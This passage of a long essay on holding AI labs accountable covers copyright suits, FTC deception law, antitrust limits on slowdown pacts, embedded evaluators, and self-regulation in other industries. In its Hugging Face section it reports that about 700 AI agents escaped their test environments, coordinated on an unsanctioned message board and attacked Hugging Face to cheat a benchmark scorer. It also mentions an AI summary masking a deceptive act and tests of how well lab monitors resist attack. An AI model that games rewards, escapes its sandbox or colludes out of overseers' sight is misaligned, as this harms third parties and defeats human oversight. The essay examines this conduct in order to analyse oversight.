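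Meta still won, because the thirteen authors had offered no evidence that its models were flooding the market with books that competed with theirs. They had argued instead that the models could repeat snippets of their text. The U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc*, mentions that Meta had trained the models to avoid memorising and reproducing too much. Chhabria thought that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing books. He also rejected Alsup's comparison between training a model and teaching schoolchildren to write, since no schoolchild can produce countless competing books. The ruling binds only those thirteen authors.

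### What Anthropic paid, and the rulings of 2026

Anthropic settled the *Bartz* case in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. The law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per book for deliberate infringement, so a jury could have awarded from $360 million to $72 billion.

The settlement resembles what Michael Walzer asks of people with dirty hands, a definite penalty that they do not set entirely for themselves. It seems unlikely to deter the next company. Anthropic paid four years after the first downloads, and it announced $13 billion of new investment the week it settled. A young company that expects to grow that fast may conclude that copying first and paying later is cheaper.

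The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected Ross Intelligence's fair use defence in 2026, according to the news digest Ethics.dev. Ross had copied headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in the Westlaw database, to build a competing research service. In copyright law, competing with the owner of the copied work counts against a company. Nothing in these cases suggests that competing with other AI developers helps its defence. Ross's product differed from a general-purpose model, which does not replace one particular database.

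In the *New York Times*'s case against OpenAI, the Justice Department sided with AI developers, arguing that training a language model on copyrighted work can be fair use. The judges do not have to accept that argument.

### When a safety promise becomes an advertising claim

Copyright law applied to the AI companies without their consent. A voluntary safety promise can also acquire legal force, because Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The agency has applied this test to privacy policies since the 1990s. Most companies did not have to publish a privacy policy, but those that did could violate the Act by not following it.

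If a lab advertises that outside experts test every model before release, then skips the tests because a rival has announced a launch for the same week, it has misled any customer who relied on the claim. The rival's launch may explain the decision, but it is not a factor in the legal test for deception.

Section 5 also bans unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits "to consumers or to competition." A lab could therefore argue that an early release gave buyers more choice or lower prices. But it would have to show a benefit to the market, and its own fear of losing customers is not one.

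Deception law is a weaker check on safety frameworks than this suggests. It protects consumers, and few people choose a chatbot because its maker has promised to pause training if a model becomes too dangerous. A false security commitment is more likely to count as deception when business customers read it before signing a contract. A company can also openly withdraw a promise before it would have to break it, as Anthropic did in February 2026. A first violation usually leads to an order rather than a fine, with penalties if the company breaks the order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had broken such an order. Strict enforcement could also reward companies for saying less about safety, since a lab that makes no promises can't be charged with breaking them.

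The FTC has begun an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, reported on 30 September, when both companies faced scrutiny over security incidents they had not previously disclosed (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). Two weeks later the agency sent each company a civil subpoena (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The FTC confirmed the subpoenas (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

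Each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and asks for marketing materials, privacy policies, and documents on security incidents and safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) attributes these details to one person familiar with the inquiry. The request for marketing materials fits a deception case, in which investigators compare what a company told customers with what it did. Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Such demands help the government prepare for a possible lawsuit, but they are not an accusation.

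Ethics.dev summarises an FTC warning that businesses cannot shift liability to their AI agents, because consumer protection duties still apply when a company automates a decision. A company is therefore responsible if its agent deceives a customer. Blaming an AI agent resembles blaming competitive pressure, since both excuses place the cause of a wrong outside the company. The warning gives some indication of how the FTC might respond to the competition excuse, though the agency has not ruled on it.

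### Mission and profit in company law

Company law can reach a safety decision before anyone has suffered harm, by specifying what directors may consider. The best example is OpenAI. It began as a non-profit, and the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and their assets. When OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, it needed both officials not to object. They agreed in October 2025, on conditions:

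- The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the new corporation and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and must ignore the financial interests of stockholders.
- A safety committee of the non-profit can require changes to a model or stop its release.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to how it is governed.

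The second condition nearly forbids competitive pressure as a reason. A director who wants to shorten a safety test because OpenAI would lose customers during a delay is weighing stockholders' financial interests. But OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so a director could present the replaceability argument as an argument about the mission, by claiming that humanity would suffer if a less careful company built it first. The two officials could dispute this argument, but only if they learned that the directors had relied on it.

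Anthropic's directors have more freedom because they may weigh profit against the company's public purpose. Delaware law protects their decision about that balance if they were informed and had no personal interest in it, unless nobody of sound judgment would have approved it. At a listed company, stockholders need 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if that is less, to sue over the balance. The public cannot sue over it. Delaware law would probably protect directors whether they gave up revenue for safety or accepted more risk to keep pace with a rival.

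Anthropic therefore warns investors in its offering documents that its mission may cost them money, and that falling behind rivals may too. Mowshowitz thought the filing stated the second risk bluntly. The company has to disclose competition as a risk to investors, but disclosing it does not excuse anything the company does in response.

A share offering also makes a company liable for some false statements about safety. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares can recover losses if the registration statement contained an important falsehood, without proving that the company intended to deceive them. The usual statutory protection for forecasts does not cover a company's first public offering. This liability gave Anthropic a strong reason to tell investors in November 2026 that it had reached a threshold in its scaling policy. After an accident, however, the remedy would compensate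 shareholders for a fall in the share price but would not compensate the accident's other victims.

### A government that agrees with the companies

The United States government has been more receptive to the argument from competition than its courts have. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, describes a race for global dominance in AI and calls for the removal of rules that hold American developers back. It tells agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding whether to fund AI projects there. It also orders a review of FTC investigations that began under President Biden, to make sure they do not unduly burden innovation.

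When he launched the plan, President Trump said nobody could run a successful AI programme while paying for every book or article a model learned from, and that China was not doing so. OpenAI had made nearly the same argument to his administration four months earlier. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order said American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

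There is a serious case for this policy. Chinese labs can ignore rules that bind their American competitors. If Chinese models become the best in the world, other countries will build on them, and the Chinese government will have more influence over what those models may say and whom they may help. AI also has military uses, and a country that falls behind cannot count on its rivals to hold back. Lawmakers understand new technology poorly, so early rules may burden developers without preventing harm. A large company can handle fifty different state laws more easily than a new one can. The plan also made some provision for safety, calling for research into how models work and tests of the dangers they pose to national security.

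The argument works better against some rules than others. A year-long licensing process could make American labs lose their lead, but a duty to report accidents would hardly slow them. American policy has also been inconsistent. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200 chip, which is much more powerful than the chips it could previously sell there. Supporters say such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, but a government that considered the race decisive would have reason to keep the chips out of China. In June 2026 the same government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, so it does not always put speed first.

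### Why rivals may not agree to slow down

A lab that says it cannot slow down alone could try to agree with its rivals to slow down together, but antitrust law makes that difficult. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat the worst agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the reasons for them. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm an agreement does to competition against the good it does.

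Suppose three labs each agree to release no more than one major model a year. Their customers keep paying $20 a month for products that improve more slowly, and none of the three will break the agreement to offer something better. Even if the labs have a good reason, this looks like an agreement to restrict output.

O'Keefe (2021), in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, explains why a safety motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against one another on price. It argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do inferior work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978. The Court wrote, "We may assume that competition is not entirely conducive to ethical behavior", but said this was no reason under the Sherman Act to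 do away with competition. It added that exempting dangerous products would amount to repealing the Act. O'Keefe notes that the engineers' argument closely resembles the argument for agreements not to race in AI, and cites *Racing to the Precipice* as an example of the latter.

The Supreme Court thus accepted the same factual claim about competition that AI executives make, but denied that it justified their preferred remedy. It left the remedy to Congress, which can change the law.

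O'Keefe looks for a narrower defense in the rule of reason, which courts have sometimes applied to the ethical codes of professions. In 1999, for example, the Supreme Court required a full analysis of a dentists' code that restricted advertising, because patients know much less than dentists and misleading advertisements might harm them. A professional body of AI engineers could adopt a rule against building unsafe AI and defend it in the same way. The rule could not directly set prices or output, and it would have to correct a market failure, such as customers' inability to tell whether a model is safe.

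He claims only that this argument is plausible enough to deserve a full hearing, not that the engineers would win. The argument also has a large gap, because the benefits have to go to customers and danger to the public at large does not count. An agreement that protected buyers from unreliable models would fit the precedents better than one that protected strangers from a biological weapon, although most advocates of a slowdown want the second kind. AI engineers also don't yet have the professional body the plan requires. Finally, the plan relies on engineers having no obvious financial interest in the rule, whereas companies that agreed to limit the pace of development would have one.

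### The request for an exemption

Amodei asked for government help with this obstacle in his September essay. Within days, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Ferguson worried that new rules would keep challengers out while the exemption let established companies stop competing with one another.

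Others in the government have used similar language. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Ferguson's objection is strongest if the companies choose the pace themselves and weaker if a public body sets and checks the limit, because then the companies would not control how much they compete.

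Some officials have been more open to safety collaborations between labs. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior American official wanted to hear more about possible collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. The EU antitrust chief in the headline says competition in AI mitigates risk, whereas the race models treat competition between labs as a source of risk.

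Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrower antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to keep fear of antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. Sharing information about a hacking method or a dangerous flaw is much easier to defend than a joint limit on new models, because customers gain from safer products and the companies can still compete on everything else.

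Official guidance could achieve part of this without a new law. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. They are now working on a replacement, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In November the Chamber, a business lobby, published the views of a panel of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. Several suggested that companies describe a plan to the Justice Department or the FTC and ask whether the agency would challenge it. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another opposed even guidance that balanced safety against competition, citing the engineers' case. The panel was anonymous and the Chamber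 gave no vote count, so the publication is a better record of the arguments than of how many experts hold each view.

Antitrust law already leaves the companies more room than their request implies. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes allow collective safety work, with varying degrees of legal protection. A company may also slow down on its own, since that involves no agreement for antitrust law to punish. Rivals may even lobby together for a law that slows all of them, because the Supreme Court has long protected such lobbying as petitioning the government. Antitrust law is a good reason not to sign a private pact on the speed of development, but it does not explain why a lab shortens its own tests or opposes a law that would bind its competitors too.

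A lawsuit may soon test how far AI developers can legally coordinate. In September 2026 plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which they said could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They will need evidence of an agreement, since companies may respond separately to the same danger. In his public reply to Amodei, Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic on outside evaluators but set no common pace. If a judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs can demand the companies' private messages, which would show whether the executives went further.

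## Can outside evaluators working inside a lab hold it to account?

Embedded evaluators are the part of Amodei's plan that each company can adopt without an agreement with its rivals, so antitrust law does not stand in the way. The evaluators see much of what employees see, compare it with what the company has promised, and report to people without that access. They have already told the public things that the companies had not. But they work on terms that the companies write and can withdraw, and an experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests that auditors' terms strongly affect whether they tell the truth.

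### What Anthropic has agreed to

Anthropic chooses its own evaluators. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture in September, and *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added the non-profit METR in October. The company also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and is talking to Hugging Face. Anthropic wants expert evaluators who hold no equity in the company they assess and do not depend on it financially. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic also decides who meets them. The auditors required by the White House Accord have the same weakness, because each company hires its own.

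Accenture is a hard case for the criterion about money. In December 2025, the company and Anthropic set up a joint business group to help large companies adopt Claude, so Accenture earns more if the models it evaluates sell well. Accenture is far too big to depend on Anthropic, but the managers of the joint group would not welcome a damaging report from their colleagues.

Six METR employees working inside Anthropic have company hardware, a workspace and access to internal tools. Their access is nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to observe models during training, follow decisions about them and talk to staff. Ordinary outside testers usually get a few weeks with a nearly finished model.

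In his September essay, Amodei gave evaluators the job of reporting incidents. Anthropic conceded a few days later that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report what they find. Suppose an evaluator learns, three days before a model's planned release, that the model has been hiding its actions. Without a standard, the evaluator has to decide whether to warn the managers, the board, the government or the public, and in what order.

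Anthropic gave up its veto over the publication of METR's risk assessments, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026, Clubic). It can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). METR may tell readers that Anthropic has removed something and whether its findings depended on it. These terms improve on the earlier ones, under which Anthropic could have blocked all of METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed another part of the August report. Anthropic made no redactions to that review, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

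METR takes no payment from the labs for its assessments and is funded by donations. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in new funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation, but Anthropic says nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluators in general.

The evaluators cannot stop a release. A bad report might alarm customers and investors, and a regulator might use it as evidence, but Anthropic makes the decision and says it remains responsible for the safety of its models. The better publishing terms also do not cover all of METR's work. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, METR (2026) tested the model through the same kind of connection that customers use, with some extra information from the company. Anthropic could review and edit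 METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI has promised evaluators similar access, and an investigation it allowed in August 2026 gives some idea of how it treats outsiders. That July, while OpenAI was testing models on a benchmark of hacking skills, some of its agents broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face to try to cheat on the test.

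OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, examine what the agents had done. According to Greenblatt's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were each supposed to be working alone had used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to find out how the automatic scorer worked, and they seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. The investigation corrected a serious underestimate, since the public had until then believed that one or two agents carried out the attack (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026).

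According to a statement reposted by beSpacific (2026), three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI had planned on two days but invited them back twice when the first data was too thin. It gave them about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and redacted almost nothing that mattered to their conclusions.

The main restriction was scope. The investigators could study the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, mostly during a single week in July. The agreement did not cover the agents' use of unsanctioned message boards in training since May, the continuation of the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after that week, or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents had done but could not judge whether OpenAI should have prevented it, which is the question that matters most for accountability.

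OpenAI published its own account on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Greenblatt explains that the investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and that checking its claims was not part of their job, so the shared publication date does not mean they had confirmed OpenAI's account.

Readers of *Brief independent investigation* on the forum LessWrong disagreed about its value. One called it much better than a report from the company alone. Another argued that it was not independent at all, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse to invite the same people next time. That reader wanted something closer to America's air accident investigators, who don't need an airline's goodwill to examine a wreck. According to The Decoder, METR had made a milder proposal in July, asking companies to log such incidents and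 submit the most serious ones to deeper investigation.

The discussion also raised a problem that better terms would not solve. Three people could not read 1,300 long records in six days, so they had AI models read most of them. This cost OpenAI about $400,000 at its usual prices. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the incident. In one case, an AI reader's summary made a plainly deceptive act look harmless, and the investigators caught this only on a second look. They found no sign that the model had done it on purpose. Still, evaluators who depend on a lab's models to understand the lab's models provide a weaker check than their reports may suggest.

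### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has a longer relationship with Anthropic and has criticised it in public. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) also published a second version of the review, covering changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. METR had no authority over Anthropic, but it had at least got the company to revise its argument.

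The review of Anthropic's August report was more favourable. METR agreed that the risk was low, but questioned how the company had described a speed-up that METR put at 1.97, just short of the policy's threshold of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. The public version put the speed-up below two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Only someone who had read both versions could have told the public that Anthropic was less certain in private.

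METR reviewed the report as part of a larger study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, for which the company shared extensive internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI itself, with substantial uncertainty. The assessment opens with a warning that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could speed up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss.

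Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. In a letter of 4 December, Pip White, who heads the company's British and Irish business, refused to give the committee the unredacted report (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

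Secrecy is justified in part because, if Anthropic has found ways to speed up research, publishing them would help everyone race faster. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, so competitive pressure weakens the oversight that Amodei proposed to counter that pressure. A government body that can keep secrets, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, could read the full evidence and say whether it supports METR's conclusions.

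Some of METR's work depends less on trust than a judgment that risk is low, which gives a reader little to check. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. Later that year a METR employee did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood. At both companies, the tests revealed new weaknesses, which an engineer can reproduce and repair.

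### Objections from Gyges and Karpf

The blogger SE Gyges thinks METR cannot hold Anthropic to account at all. In September, before Anthropic published its terms, Gyges (2026) raised four main objections in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

The most serious problem, in Gyges's view, is that the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated people in a company's finance department could not audit that company.

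Gyges also objects to METR's funding. METR refuses cash from the labs but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth a great deal. Some of its funding is also indirectly linked to Anthropic. METR received $10 million from a programme at RAND, which had received money from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the RAND money would go, but admits having no proof.

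The third objection is that METR is much smaller than Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees, few of whom work directly on evaluating models, while Anthropic has thousands. The final objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement. Gyges notes that a company cannot opt out of oversight that the law requires, and that METR's staff know they could lose their access if they "don't play nice".

Karpf also argues that pay would leave the evaluators either compromised or outmatched. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators work in Anthropic's offices, use the same skills and earn a fifth as much, he expects them to apply for jobs there eventually. If they earn the same, he thinks the money will come from people who have invested heavily in Anthropic.

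METR's published conclusions count against the simplest version of these objections. An organisation that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have said publicly that the company's safety argument was inadequate, or that it had plausibly crossed a threshold. But friendship and future job prospects can influence evaluators in ways that a report doesn't show. An evaluator may give a friend the benefit of the doubt or put off an awkward question. Outsiders could not detect this in METR's work because they cannot see the evidence.

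METR has described its role more modestly than Amodei has. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it denied having claimed "to have audited anything" or to provide meaningful oversight. It said a larger role would depend on governments requiring access, companies granting it and METR hiring enough people. Much of this agrees with Gyges's view. METR has since gained more money and far better access at Anthropic, but the law still doesn't require companies to grant that access.

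Anthropic replies that outsiders with deep access can check what it cannot safely publish. It wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as its own staff do. Using several evaluators could also make it less dependent on METR's friendships. The small number of evaluators is less of a problem than Gyges suggests, because six people can look closely at the few decisions that matter most, such as whether a model is safe enough to release. But they cannot watch a whole company, and would have to rely on staff to tell them where to look.

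Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. If a second team can repeat a test and get the same answer, the first team's social ties to the lab matter less.

### Bank supervisors and Arthur Andersen

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison does not fit Anthropic's present arrangement well. Gyges considers it deliberately misleading, but that is hard to reconcile with the rest of the proposal, in which Amodei also asked governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies.

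METR has none of the protections that American law gives bank examiners. Examiners have a right to see a bank's records, and the bank cannot make them leave. Their agencies can order the bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its executives. One agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, charges the banks for its work, but it sets the fees itself and no bank can refuse to pay. A senior examiner must wait a year before taking a job at a bank he or she has been examining.

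METR does better than bank examiners in one respect, because it publishes its conclusions and says where it has had to leave something out. Bank examiners' reports are confidential, so depositors usually learn nothing from them.

Embedded supervisors with strong legal powers can still fail to use them, because they can become too patient with the people they see every day. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, what had gone wrong with its supervision. People at the New York Fed told him that examiners deferred too much to the banks. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable the bank was and had not made it fix known problems quickly enough.

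Karpf prefers a comparison with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the accounts of the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in December 2001. Andersen staff had offices in Enron's headquarters, and Enron's chief accounting officer had come from Andersen. In 2000 Enron paid the firm $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen partner Carl Bass objected to some of Enron's accounting and lost his role advising on it after Enron complained.

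Andersen's situation partly resembles that of evaluators at the AI labs. Andersen had plenty of access, but access alone did not help because the client could get rid of a person who used it against the client's wishes. METR differs from Andersen in that Anthropic does not pay it. Accenture is more like Andersen because it has other business with the company it evaluates.

The law already required listed companies to have their accounts audited when Enron, Karpf's example of what happens without government enforcement, was in business. But Enron could choose its auditor and reward the firm with other work. Congress changed some of this in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, made some of them wait a year before taking senior finance jobs there, and created a public board to inspect auditors. A law requiring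 labs to admit evaluators would therefore answer Gyges's fourth objection but could leave the others unanswered.

### How Gujarat got its auditors to tell the truth

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had the same problem with pollution audits. The state's High Court had made yearly audits compulsory for many plants in 1996, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years. They divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One kept the old system. For the other they made four changes:

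1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a plant could not reward a helpful one.
3. Other technicians visited a random sample of the plants soon afterwards and took the same readings again.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The repeat visits showed that about 59% of plants exceeded the limit for dust and soot, while auditors under the old system had reported about 7%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a standard. Even auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the arrangement mattered as well as the auditors' character.

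The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system. If the readings follow a bell curve, a typical plant in the reformed group was cleaner than about 58% of plants under the old system. The improvement was modest, but the reform did not change the pollution limits. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of penalties from the regulator.

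Duflo and colleagues tested the changes mostly as a package, so their experiment cannot show which one an AI scheme needs most. The table compares each change with current practice at Anthropic. It does the same for the regulator's power to punish, which both groups of plants in the experiment already faced.

| In Gujarat | At Anthropic today | What copying it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The company picks its evaluators | A public body and a longer list of qualified evaluators |
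| Fixed fee from a central pool | Donors fund METR; Accenture and Anthropic invest their own money | A compulsory levy on developers |
| Repeat measurements by others | Redactions stop outsiders from repeating METR's main study | A second team with the same access |
| Extra pay for accuracy | METR takes no fee | Questions whose answers somebody can verify later |
| A regulator that could close a plant | Evaluators cannot stop a release | A law |

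The central pool would be the easiest to copy. It would resolve Karpf's question about who pays, and a generous fee would make evaluators less likely to leave for jobs at the labs. Random assignment is harder because only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and each new team that learns a lab's secrets might leak them. A regulator could begin by choosing from a short list and changing the team every few years.

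The comparison is weakest on measurement. A technician can measure a chimney's emissions with a probe, but nobody can measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe. A single figure close to a limit proves nothing, even though Anthropic's figure of just under two looks a little like the suspicious readings in Gujarat. The researchers there could draw conclusions from the pattern only because they had hundreds of readings and had checked them against the true values.

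A second team can check the answers to many of the questions evaluators ask, such as whether a safeguard blocks an attack, whether the company reported an incident, or whether a calculation follows from internal records. Anthropic could begin such checks without waiting for a law. It could ask another of its evaluators to repeat a sample of METR's measurements without seeing METR's results, and let both teams publish how closely they agreed.

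## How has self-regulation worked in other industries?

A court order and a regulator backed the reformed audits in Gujarat. Other industries have tried to regulate themselves with less support, and the kind of support was very different in three American cases. Chemical companies wrote a code but did not punish members that ignored it. Nuclear power companies inspected one another while insurers and a regulator followed the results. Boeing's own employees certified much of the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf.

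### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged every chemical company's reputation, because most Americans did not distinguish one from another. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the main American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada, and made it a condition of membership.

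The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes listed procedures companies should have but set no limits on pollution. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could meet that requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

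*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme reduced pollution. American factories have to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government, and the paper used these reports for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

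Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, polluted more than comparable companies, and after 1990 they improved more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the ten years studied, but only non-members began improving faster after the programme started. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it.

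The evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members is weaker than the evidence that the programme did not help them. When King and Lenox compared each company only with its own past, the difference was no longer statistically significant. However, few companies joined or left after 1990, so this test had little data to draw on. King and Lenox also acknowledged that members might have done better on outcomes the study did not measure, such as accidents.

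King and Lenox offer two explanations. If an association cannot keep bad performers out, it may attract companies that want to hide among better ones, which economists call adverse selection. If it cannot check its members' work, they may adopt the code on paper and skip the effort, which is called moral hazard. The data fit moral hazard better. Most of the polluting members already belonged to the association when it adopted the programme, so they had not joined to hide behind it, and King and Lenox found no rush of polluting companies to join afterwards.

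The programme later became stricter. One of its vice presidents pointed to a new management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member needed certification from an outside party. Two studies looked for an improvement after that change, and neither found one on average:

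- Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, examined emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010.
- Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

Accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest benefit. But a certifier can confirm that a company has the right procedures without finding out whether it pollutes less. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King later listed common features of successful programmes, which include outside checks and either pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline members. Responsible Care added outside checks in 2005, and the two studies suggest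 that they were not enough by themselves.

### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission called for strict federal standards and said the industry should also set and police its own. That December the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes the US nuclear industry's response to the Three Mile Island accident as a surprising success for "communitarian regulation", in which companies hold one another to shared standards. Industry officials told him that before the accident each company had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards they understood that one company's accident could ruin the rest. The blogger Jack Devanney adds a financial reason for companies to care about one another's safety.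 Under the Price-Anderson Act, all reactor owners have to contribute if an accident costs more than the responsible company's own insurance covers, so they in effect insure one another.

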